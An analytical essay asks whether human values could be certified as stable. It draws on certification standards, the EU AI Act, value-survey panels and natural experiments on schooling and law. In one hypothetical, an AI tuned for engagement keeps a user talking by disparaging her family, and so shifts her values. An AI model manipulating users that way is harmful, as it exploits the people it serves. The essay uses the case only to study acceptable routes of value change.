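# Can human values be certified as stable while education, trauma, law, markets and contact with new minds change them?

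## What would be certified, and what counts as a change of values

A certificate is a statement by an identified issuer that a named object has a defined property, under stated conditions and for a stated period. Inspectors issue certificates for lifts, laboratories and welders. The question of whether anyone could certify human values as stable is newer, and comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act on human values. The usual alignment methods treat those values as fixed, but people's values change as they go through school, lose relatives, change jobs and live under new laws, and may now also change through conversation with these AI systems. Anyone who promises that such a system is safe to live with therefore has to address value change.

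### Values, and what people confuse with them

The psychologist Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Honesty is a value in this sense because it applies in business, sport and marriage. He distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for those close by), tradition, conformity and security. The order in which a person ranks these values characterises that person. Nearly every act serves some values and works against others, and the trade-off between them guides the act. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition but work against stimulation. A change of values can therefore be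 only a change in their order, with no value gained or lost.

Several related terms are narrower than "value". An attitude is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as a party or a policy. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow in certain situations. A preference ranks one option above another, and economists usually infer it from choices. A moral judgement is a verdict on whether a particular act or decision is right. Any of these can change while a person's values stay the same.

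*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Survey research has a similar problem with one well-known set of questions, which sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they want their country to put first. Schwartz reports that replacing the item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs substantially changed the number of materialists. The jobs item yields more of them when unemployment is high and the prices item when inflation is high, so the number can change with the economy even if nobody's values do.

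People's moral judgements can vary without any outside event. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients. On average, people reversed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants had started weighing fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. Researchers cannot tell from the choices alone which reversals reflect a considered change of mind.

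A change of values is a change in what someone holds important for its own sake. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes three forms: a new value replaces an old one on the same matter, a new value joins those already there, or an existing value becomes more exact, as when someone who took honesty to mean never saying false things comes to object to other kinds of deception. Schwartz's definition adds a fourth, in which existing values change in relative importance. Ammann excludes conduct under duress, since a person who obeys at gunpoint has changed only what she does. Ammann also requires that the change could have gone another way; otherwise it would be the development of a value the person already held. That condition makes sense but is hard to apply, because nobody can observe how the person's values would have changed in other circumstances.

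Whether values count as stable also depends on whose values are being certified. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 rank tradition above self-direction. Over twenty years, 300 adults die, 240 of them from the traditional side, and 300 young people come of age, 90 of whom share that ranking. The traditional side shrinks from 600 to 450 although no one has changed their values. Certificates for each living person or each generation (people born around the same time) would not show this shift, because only the generations' shares of the town changed. If instead half the town exchanged rankings with the other half, the average would stay the same, and a certificate for the whole population would not show that individuals had changed.

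### The parts of a certificate

A usable certificate has an object, a property, conditions, a period, evidence, an issuer and grounds for withdrawal. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC set out the standard vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020). The property must be a "specified requirement", meaning a stated need or expectation. Certification means that a third party attests, on evidence, that the object meets this requirement. The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the object. That last condition is hard to meet for values, because every possible issuer is a person, or a body made up of persons, with a stake in what other people come to value.

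ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A promise that values will stay stable is about the future, so in these terms an issuer could at most confirm that it is plausible. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee by itself.

Certification under the European Union's AI Act illustrates these parts. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a certificate for a high-risk AI system names the provider, identifies the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions of validity. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the certifying body decides whether they require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits validity to five years for AI covered by existing product legislation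 and four years for a list of sensitive uses. It also requires the certifying body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

All of this concerns the AI system and the way its provider manages quality. A certificate about values could have any of three objects.

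- **The AI system.** An issuer could attest that a particular version, under particular test conditions, does not push users' values in some specified way. This is closest to existing practice, since an issuer can identify the version, test it again and withdraw the certificate when it changes.
- **The people.** An issuer could attest that the values of some group will stay within limits. ISO/IEC do allow a person to be the object of a certificate, but a welder's certificate covers a skill. An issuer who vouched for a person's values would be vouching for the effects of every school, death and employer in that person's life. Withdrawal is stranger still. An AI system that loses its certificate can go back to its maker for repair, and nobody should want the equivalent for a person.
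- **The process that joins them.** An issuer could attest to the rules under which the system deals with people: what it may do to persuade them, what it must disclose, who keeps records, and how a user can object or leave.

### Four meanings of "stable"

The property is harder to pin down than the object, because "stable" has at least four meanings. Write r(t) for a person's ranking of values at time t, and d for the number of pairs of values whose order differs between two rankings. (Ten values make 45 pairs.) Then "stable" can mean:

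1. no change: d between r(0) and r(t) is zero throughout the period;
2. change within a bound: that distance never exceeds some number k;
3. return after a disturbance: the ranking may move, but within a set time it comes back to what it was before;
4. change only by acceptable routes: the ranking may end up anywhere, provided that each change came about in a permissible way.

An invented example shows how much these differ. At sixteen, Hanne ranks five values in this order: tradition, security, benevolence, achievement, self-direction. Five values make ten pairs, and suppose the bound is three. School and university teach her to argue, and self-direction rises to third place. At thirty she loses her brother. For some months security and the people close to her matter most, but within two years she returns to the order she had before his death. Then a new law bans the fireworks her family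 has always let off at New Year, and she obeys it reluctantly. At thirty-eight she takes a sales job paid on commission, and achievement rises to second place and stays there. Finally, she talks with an AI system about her plans every day for several years, and self-direction rises to first place.

| Episode | Ranking afterwards | Pairs reversed since sixteen | No change? | Within three pairs? | Back within two years? | Acceptable route? |
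|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | tradition, security, self-direction, benevolence, achievement | 2 | No | Yes | No | Depends on how her teachers taught |
| Bereavement | at first security, benevolence, tradition, self-direction, achievement; later as before | 3, then 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Probably: nobody set out to change her |
| Fireworks ban | as before | 2 | Yes | Yes | Nothing to return from | Nothing to judge |
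| Sales job | tradition, achievement, security, self-direction, benevolence | 3 | No | Yes | No | Depends on what she knew when she took it |
| Talk with the AI | self-direction, tradition, achievement, security, benevolence | 6 | No | No | No | Depends on what the system did and why |

The strictest meaning of stability rules out almost everything, including an ordinary education, and is nearly impossible to check. If people reverse up to a fifth of their answers within two weeks, as they did in the kidney study, a test like that would show change in people whose values had not changed, so any bound on change has to be wider than this noise.

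A bound can also miss gradual change. None of Hanne's episodes reversed more than three of the ten pairs compared with the ranking just before it, but by the end six pairs were reversed from her original ranking. An issuer who restarts the count at each renewal could certify her as stable every time, however far she drifted overall.

Defining stability as a return to earlier values after a disturbance fits bereavement well but schooling badly. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) applies this view to people in general, saying that they compromise in the short term and tend to realign with their values later. Its example is an employee who prizes honesty and withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. But her ranking of values may never have changed. In that case, only her conduct would return to what it was. Someone who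 watched only conduct would likewise have mistaken the fireworks ban for a loss of tradition.

The fourth meaning gives no verdict until someone supplies facts that the ranking does not contain. Suppose that the AI laid out options that Hanne had not considered and encouraged her to test them on friends. Or suppose that its maker had tuned it to keep her talking, and it had found that running down her family did the trick. The final order is the same in both stories, and most people would object only to the second. (What exactly makes a change acceptable is a matter of long dispute.)

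The first three meanings lead to an outcome guarantee, a promise about which values people will end up with. The fourth leads to a process guarantee, a promise about how values may and may not change, whatever the result.

### The case for fixed tastes

Some economists would deny that Hanne's values ever changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include skill and information. They think economists who attribute the change to tastes have given up on explaining it.

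"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" models a household that combines market goods, time and skill to produce the things it wants, such as the enjoyment of music. The utility function U(M, Z) gives the satisfaction from each combination of music enjoyment (M) and everything else (Z), and it stays the same for life. M depends on the hours spent listening and on a stock of "music capital" built up by past listening. As the stock grows, an hour of listening yields more enjoyment. This lowers the shadow price of enjoyment, which is the value of the goods and time needed to produce one unit, so the person consumes more of it. An onlooker would see a growing love of music, but the theory explains the same behavior by a constant taste and a falling price. With heroin, past use runs the stock down, which raises the shadow price of euphoria. If demand for euphoria responds little to that price, the user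 takes more heroin and gets less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way, as changing what buyers believe, correctly or not, that a product will do for them. They also explain why older people adapt less to a new environment without assuming that tastes differ with age. Older people have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills, so learning them is less worthwhile. Hanne's last episode would easily fit this account. The AI taught her how to plan for herself, which made independence easier, so she chose more of it.

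A person's behaviour cannot by itself show whether her tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis of stable tastes "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its results. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of the later literature, explains that a choice reflects tastes, constraints, information and skill together, while an observer sees only the choice and some of the constraints. An analyst who assumes complex enough preferences can therefore reconcile any series of choices with constant tastes after the fact, if necessary by positing an unobservable change in something else. A change in tastes could explain the same choices. Experiments do not solve this problem, because a test of whether preferences are stable has to assume that people choose rationally, and a test of rationality has to assume stable preferences. Asking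 people helps only partly, because values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions (Schwartz 2022), and someone who wants to think of herself as consistent may attribute a real change of preference to circumstances (Jacobs 2016).

Ammann argues against the related idea that people hold all their later values latently from the start. Human minds are limited and people keep encountering things they had never conceived of, so they cannot already have had a stance on each. This seems right about particular values, but it is a weaker objection to Stigler and Becker, whose fixed tastes are few and general enough ("distinction" is one) to cover situations nobody foresaw.

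If tastes never change, as the fixed-tastes thesis holds, then everyone qualifies as stable in advance, including the heroin user and the victim of a false advertisement, and the certificate protects no one. Behaviour cannot settle at which level values count as having changed, or by which measure, so the certificate's specification (the exact statement of the property being certified) would have to stipulate both. It would also have to cover beliefs and skills, because on the economists' account those, rather than tastes, are what a persuader changes.

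### The double demand

Any guarantee about value change should prevent anyone from remaking people without stopping people from changing their own minds. Concern about AI and persuasion tends to focus on the first requirement. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model populations that use AI frequently and draw attention to the second. They warn that alignment that does not adapt risks lock-in, where present values are so entrenched that later revision becomes very unlikely.

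It is hard for an outcome guarantee to meet both demands. A bound of zero would have put Hanne's university in breach, while a bound of six would have let an AI system move her all the way to her final ranking by any means. A system that returned her to her sixteen-year-old values after every disturbance would fully satisfy the third meaning but undo her education. A process guarantee doesn't fix a person's final values, so it can in principle meet both demands, but only if its issuer can say which ways of changing values are acceptable and can find out how that person's values changed.

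## Surveys over time: how much values move in ordinary life

Setting a bound on value change requires knowing how far values move when nothing unusual happens. The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every few years. They summarise the answers in three ways, and a group can look steady on one measure while changing a lot on another.

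### Three measures of stability

Rank-order stability measures how well people keep their positions relative to each other on a single value. If those who cared most about security in 2010 still care most in 2020, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is close to 1, and if the old ratings don't predict the new ones, it is close to 0. The average level is the group's mean rating. Within-person ordering is the way one person ranks their own values, and researchers measure its stability by correlating that person's rankings at two dates. This comes closest to the count of reversed pairs in Hanne's case.

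Suppose three people rate the importance of security and freedom out of ten in 2010 and again in 2020, and all three give freedom a 6 both times.

| | Security in 2010 | 2020, if all three rise | 2020, if Ada and Cem trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Cem | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlation with 2010 | – | 1 | −1 |
| People who put security above freedom | 0 | 3 | 0 |

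If all three rise, rank-order stability is perfect, even though the average has doubled and everyone has reversed their priorities. If Ada and Cem trade places, rank-order stability is as low as it can be, even though the average is unchanged and all three still put freedom first.

### What panels of adults show

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and called their value priorities "highly stable" (*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, 2016). The rank-order correlations were .58 to .60, according to *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a summary on Sociotype's commercial website. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the same results as moderate stability (*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, 2024). That seems more accurate, because with a correlation of .6, people's earlier ratings account for only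 about 36% of the variance in later ones.

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) studied 1,599 Dutch people who answered seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order correlations, which measure how well people keep their positions relative to one another, averaged .53 from one survey to the next and .44 over the full twelve years. The average importance of achievement and conformity hardly changed. Millennials, the youngest group, came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction.

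The correlation between a person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020 averaged .61. If someone's top value fell to seventh place and the other eight kept their order, the correlation would be .65. Correlations varied widely between people. Millennials averaged .48 and baby-boomers .64, a quarter of the whole sample came in below .47, and at least one person almost reversed their ranking (−.97). A large minority would therefore fall outside a bound that suits the average adult.

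Even .61 probably overstates how stable an individual's values are. Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so the rankings of two strangers would also correlate. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports that teenagers' value profiles correlated at .66 on average over three years, but at only .45 when the researchers looked at what was distinctive about each teenager.

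In real data, as in the table, rank order can stay fairly stable while the average level changes. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. Rank-order correlations were high, at .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four, while the group came to care more about conservation (security, conformity and tradition). *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, also finds moderate to high rank-order stability and small changes, which rarely match what theory predicts.

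Short panels can also give the wrong direction of change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed 18 years of answers from 242 German peace activists and sympathisers, who were about 28 at the start. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years and was back at 4.76 by their mid-forties. A three-year study of people in their early thirties would have recorded only the fall. The importance of conservation rose steadily from 4.67 to 5.16, about half a point in 18 years. If a certificate had to be renewed every four years, the check at each renewal could miss a change that slow.

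### Lasting change or noise

Most of the apparent change in the Dutch survey's first year must have been temporary, or an effect of careless or uncertain answers. The average rank-order correlation between 2008 and 2009 was .53. If the shortfall from a perfect correlation were all lasting change, and the same amount of change happened every year, the correlation after twelve years would be .53 to the twelfth power, which is practically zero, but it was .44. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of .75 for people who answer the same value questions six weeks apart, too short a time for many to have revised their goals in life.

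Smallenbroek and Stanciu analyzed 10,860 members of the Dutch panel and found that about half the variation in value scores comes from the same person scoring differently at different times. But individual trends over time account for only 1 to 2% of the variation, and most of the other variation within a person has no steady direction.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested directly whether changes last. They took 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which had interviewed panels of adults three times over four years. On what they call the active updating model, a person who changes her answer has a new starting point, so her second answer is the best guide to her third. On the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency with temporary deviations, so her first answer is as good a guide as her second.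 Their equation lets the data decide:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of .5 means people return to a settled level, and a φ closer to 1 means changes last. Most estimates fell between .5 and .6, and 75 of the 183 questions gave no evidence of updating.

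One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been noise, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have kept the new answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147, and Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count looks somewhat low, because the 129 assumes that nobody really changed. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others kept it by chance, then about 37 people really changed, which is still under 2% of the sample.

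These are mostly opinions and habits rather than values, though values should if anything be steadier. There were exceptions. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change at a time when political leaders were changing their positions, and on some other questions only people under about 30 were still updating. The method also can't detect a shift in which everyone moves equally far in the same direction, because α absorbs it. It could therefore miss the effect of a widely used AI system that nudged all its users the same way.

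Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that short panels make lasting change look rarer than it is. Using six long-running panels, he argues that early life leaves a strong imprint but people can still change after major transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Both points seem fair, since four years is a short time to observe a divorce or a first child, and a rate of 1% every two years would add up over a working life.

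The tendency of values to return to earlier levels after a disturbance supports a certificate that promises such a return. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (2026) describes an unusual case in which hedonism and power became more important to the astronauts and then less so during their missions, while benevolence dipped and recovered. But an issuer who tests people only twice cannot tell a lasting change from a passing one, and neither can experimenters who measure a shift right after people talk to an AI.

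### How a society changes while its adults stay put

In 1972 more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey recount. If adults rarely change their minds permanently, such shifts need another explanation, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered the best-known one. As *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes his theory, early-life conditions shape people's core values, and a society's values change as newer generations replace older ones.

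If the people who remain in a population keep their values, the shift in its average equals the share of people replaced times the gap between those who leave and those who arrive. In the hypothetical town described earlier, a 30% turnover times a gap of 50 percentage points gives the traditional side's loss of 15 points. Even with the largest possible gap, 100 points, replacement alone could not have moved that town by more than 30 points in twenty years, so a larger shift in that time would mean that the people who remained had changed too.

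Public opinion can shift because individuals change their views or because younger generations replace older ones, and sometimes both happen at the same time. US opinion moved considerably on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement.

It is less clear whether Inglehart is right about values in particular. Leijen and colleagues attribute many of the differences between young and old Dutch people to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same panel with more people and a different model, attribute most of them to age and find few generational differences apart from a weaker attachment to hedonism in older cohorts. More data of the same kind cannot settle this, because age is always survey year minus birth year. If a model fits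 the data, adding any number c to its yearly effects of age and birth year and subtracting c from its yearly effect of calendar time gives a model that fits exactly as well, since c × (age + birth year − survey year) is always zero. Researchers therefore have to add an assumption from outside the data, and their forecasts depend on it. If age explains the differences, today's young people will come to resemble today's old people and the national average may hardly move, but if birth year explains them, the average will keep moving as older people die.

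The World Values Survey has polled 76 countries at least twice since 1981, and their answers have grown further apart, above all on tolerance and self-expression. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% when pollsters first asked to 18% in the latest survey, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, though. Pollsters question different people in each round, so the survey cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. Many of its questions also concern moral judgements rather than values.

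### Forecasting one's own values

People might be able to vouch for their own values if they could foresee how those values will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) tested how well people foresee their own change. Through the website of a French television programme about happiness, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, who rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Half then answered as they would have done ten years earlier, and half as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared the change people predicted with the change remembered by people ten years older, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories.

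At every age, people predicted less change in themselves than older people reported. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over fifty. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the "end of history illusion", in which people accept that they have changed but believe they have now more or less finished changing.

The obvious weakness is that the design compares forecasts with memories. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, says that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their forecasts could still be right. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this and checked their personality results against a US study that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, actual change scored .52, remembered change .51 and predicted change .65. So people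 remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. This is good evidence, but the US study tested different people in a different country, and Quoidbach and colleagues ran no such check for values.

Another objection, which Berreby attributes to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that people can expect to change overall and still be right to predict that each particular preference will stay the same. If each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is "no change", yet the chance that at least one changes is 92%. The same applies to ratings of values. If someone's rating of security is equally likely to rise or fall by a point, today's rating is her best forecast, and in ten years she will correctly report that it moved. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 other people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person",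 and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. So Ellenberg's point cannot explain the whole effect, though it may well explain part of the result for values.

Someone who says "I know what I will value in ten years" may then be partly right, since her present ranking could be the best single guess available. But she is poorly placed to judge its margin of error, which a bound on change requires. People also act on such overconfidence. In another experiment, participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see, next week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. A person who signs away her right to revise her values because she trusts her own forecast risks the same mistake with more at stake.

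### Whether the question still means the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a questionnaire measures the same thing each time, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. To test for it, they treat the answers to several questions as signs of one underlying value. They then check whether each question tracks that value equally strongly in every group or year, and whether people who hold the value to the same degree give the same answer. If "respect" means deference to a grandmother and tolerance to her grandson, comparing their scores may not show whether their values differ.

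Smallenbroek and Stanciu ran this check across the years of the Dutch panel, and the scales they tested passed. They tested only scales with at least three questions, which left out stimulation, self-direction, and hedonism, which has a single item ("a comfortable life"). They also compared years rather than generations, so their result gives little assurance that young and old people read the questions the same way.

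A survey question can keep the same wording while the thing it asks about changes. Of Kiley and Vaisey's 183 questions, the one with the strongest sign of lasting change asked about confidence in the executive branch of the US government. The effect was concentrated in the panel that spanned the change of president between 2008 and 2010, whose later answers were about a different administration.

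Broad scores can also conceal movement. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) compared 80,814 people of different ages who took an online quiz. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that, within conformity, older people cared more about respect and less about behaving properly, and that the two trends cancelled out in the total. The quiz questioned each person only once, so the differences may reflect generation rather than ageing. Answers to the two questions on security were barely consistent with each other (a reliability of .29, where 1 is perfect), so certifying someone's "security" as stable on that quiz would mean very little.

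The stability is probably at least partly real, rather than just the result of people repeating a fixed idea of themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* finds that ratings by other people are no less stable over three years than self-ratings. But being asked about a value can lead someone to form a firmer view of it. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat every measurement of preferences as an intervention in them. An issuer who tests often enough to separate lasting change from noise may therefore affect the values being certified.

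## Natural experiments: schooling, law, war and disaster

Surveys over time show how far people's values move, but rarely why. Someone who becomes more liberal at university might have done so anyway, and people who choose to study may already differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning people to a school, a legal system or a war would show what caused the change, but it is usually impossible and often deeply unethical. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which an event outside people's control exposes some of them to a possible cause but not others who are otherwise similar. Researchers then compare the two groups.

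### Isolating a cause

Suppose pupils in one province get a new textbook, and their trust in officials averages 5.0, compared with 4.5 among the previous year's pupils. In a second province, which keeps the old book, trust rises from 4.0 to 4.2 over the same year. The final gap between the provinces (0.8) overstates the book's effect because the first province was already more trusting. The first province's rise (0.5) also overstates it, because trust rose even where the book stayed the same. Subtracting the second province's rise from the first's leaves 0.3, an estimate economists call a difference in differences.

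The estimate is right only if trust in the first province would also have risen by 0.2 without the new book. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether trust had been changing at the same rate in both provinces beforehand. The estimate is also an average, so trust might have risen by 0.3 in every pupil, or risen by 0.6 in two thirds of them and fallen by 0.3 in the rest. A certificate that limited only the average influence of a textbook, or of an AI system, would treat these two cases as the same.

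### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new high-school politics curriculum at different times. The education ministry wanted schooling to form "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". In each province, students entering high school used the new textbooks, while those a year ahead kept the old ones. For *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. In 13 of these provinces, some of the students had used the old textbooks and others the new ones.

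Their model extends the subtraction above to many provinces and years:

answer = effect of entry year + effect of province + β × new curriculum + individual variation

The variable "New curriculum" is 1 for students who studied the new curriculum and 0 for the others, so its coefficient β measures the curriculum's effect. An event such as the 2008 Sichuan earthquake could distort β only if it affected students in one school year differently from those in the next.

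The new curriculum shifted views on governance, political institutions and markets by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. A shift of 15% would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Their trust in banks, NGOs and people in general did not change, which suggests that the content of the books caused the shift. The effects also appeared among students who had left school less recently, some of them three years earlier.

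Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who come to hold a view because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the rates exceeded 20%. If half the students would have held a view anyway, a rate of 8% means that four more students in every hundred hold it.

The curriculum did not have all the effects the government wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly, and their support for environmental protection, if anything, fell. They invested less in stocks and bonds, in line with their new scepticism about markets, but they were no more active in politics and cooperated no more with ethnic minorities. Cantoni and colleagues also cite evidence that an attempt to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired.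 A curriculum's aim is therefore a poor guide to its effects, and a certifier would have to measure them.

It is unclear how far the result applies to other Chinese students. Students at Peking University were unusually good at learning textbooks, but they also have a reputation for liberal views, which may have made them harder to persuade. As a check, the researchers surveyed 347 students who had ignored the first questionnaire. The effects had the same direction as in the first sample on 8 of 12 measures, when chance alone would give about 6. But the results on governance and markets were closely similar in both samples, so those findings look the firmest.

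Most of these answers are beliefs or opinions rather than values. Whether bribery is common, for example, is a question of fact. A student could rank security and honesty as before and still support the government more, because she had come to believe from a book that its officials were honest. This is a real case of the persuasion that the fixed-tastes economists describe, and a certificate limited to values would miss it.

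### How much universities change their students

British graduates are more liberal than non-graduates on gender roles and the environment, and slightly more conservative on economics. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, asked how much of this gap universities cause. Parents who raise their children to hold liberal views may also be more likely to send them to university, which would create a gap even if teaching had no effect. She used British household surveys from 1994 to 2020 to compare graduates with their siblings who had no degree. Siblings share much of their upbringing, so the comparison removes shared influences that the surveys don't record.

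Attitude scores in her data run from 1 (least liberal) to 5 (most liberal). The last column uses her standard errors to give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data.

| Attitude | Gap between all graduates and non-graduates | After ordinary statistical controls | Between siblings | Range for the sibling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender roles | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 |
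| Environment | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.35 to 0.11 |
| Economics | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.14 |

Selection clearly accounts for much of the raw gap, but the sibling estimates are too imprecise to show that universities have no effect. The gender comparison rests on 1,278 people and the environmental one on only 268. Simon argues that both effects would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, so she reads them as small but real. That assumes a larger sample would have given the same estimates, which is uncertain. She also held people's later occupation constant, so her figures leave out any change that comes through the jobs graduates get. A certifier would need to include that change to measure the full effect of a degree.

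PsyPost's *Getting a university degree might make people more socially liberal* (2022) describes a rival British estimate by Ralph Scott, who also tried to remove selection effects. Scott found that a degree made people less authoritarian and more right-wing on economics. Times Higher Education compares the two findings and quotes Simon saying, "It's not uni that's making us liberal." Her data do not support a claim that strong, but neither study supports the idea that universities move students left on every issue.

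The effect also depends on the student. *College and the "Culture War"* compares Americans who studied the humanities, arts or social sciences with people from similar families who had no higher education. These subjects had no significant effect on moral relativism among students from liberal homes, or on moral progressivism or concern for social order among students from conservative homes. Splitting the sample makes real effects easier to miss, so these results do not rule them out. Even so, a single figure for college's effect on moral attitudes would describe few students well.

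### Marriage law and the opinions of others

A court ruling can immediately change what people are allowed to do, but it is less obvious that it changes what they think. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, distinguished people's own attitudes from perceived norms, or what they believe others think. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, they had more than 1,600 people read an article about the same-sex marriage case before the US Supreme Court ruled on it in June 2015. When the article presented a favourable ruling as likely, readers thought others were more supportive of gay marriage and became more supportive themselves.

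The real ruling affected only the perceived norm. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the decision. Respondents' personal opinions stayed flat over the five months, but their estimates of other people's support rose sharply. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that this jump was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern, and the researchers found it again in a separate dataset.

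The forecast in an article changed attitudes, but the ruling itself did not. One likely reason is that the article's effect was measured right after reading, and such a shift can fade within days. Another is that many people had already made up their minds by June 2015. The ruling also reached the whole country at once, so the survey had no unaffected group for comparison. The inference that the ruling had an effect therefore rests on how suddenly the perceived norm changed, which is decent evidence for a jump but poor evidence about slow effects. If people gradually adjust their own views to what they think others believe, a five-month survey would end too early to show it.

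People who think most of their neighbours now accept gay couples may keep their objections to themselves. Their conduct would then change without a change in their values, as with Hanne's fireworks ban.

Ofosu, Hehman and colleagues studied anti-gay bias in states that had legalised same-sex marriage before the federal ruling and in states that had not. Overall, legalisation was associated with lower bias, both stated and implicit (inferred from reaction times). But Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias had been falling and then rose after the ruling. Courthouse News quotes the researchers as suggesting that people in those states may have felt their way of life was threatened, or seen the law as an imposition on local culture. Hehman offers a slightly different explanation, that support there had not yet reached the point where a majority would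 accept the ruling.

No one has tested either explanation directly. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because states whose residents were already becoming more tolerant would have been more likely to legalise. Hehman said there is some evidence that the laws caused the change, but that the effect may run both ways (McGill University, 2019). Reverse causation is less of a concern for the backlash, because those 15 states did not choose the ruling. Hehman suspects that bias there has since levelled off or declined, but his data could not show this.

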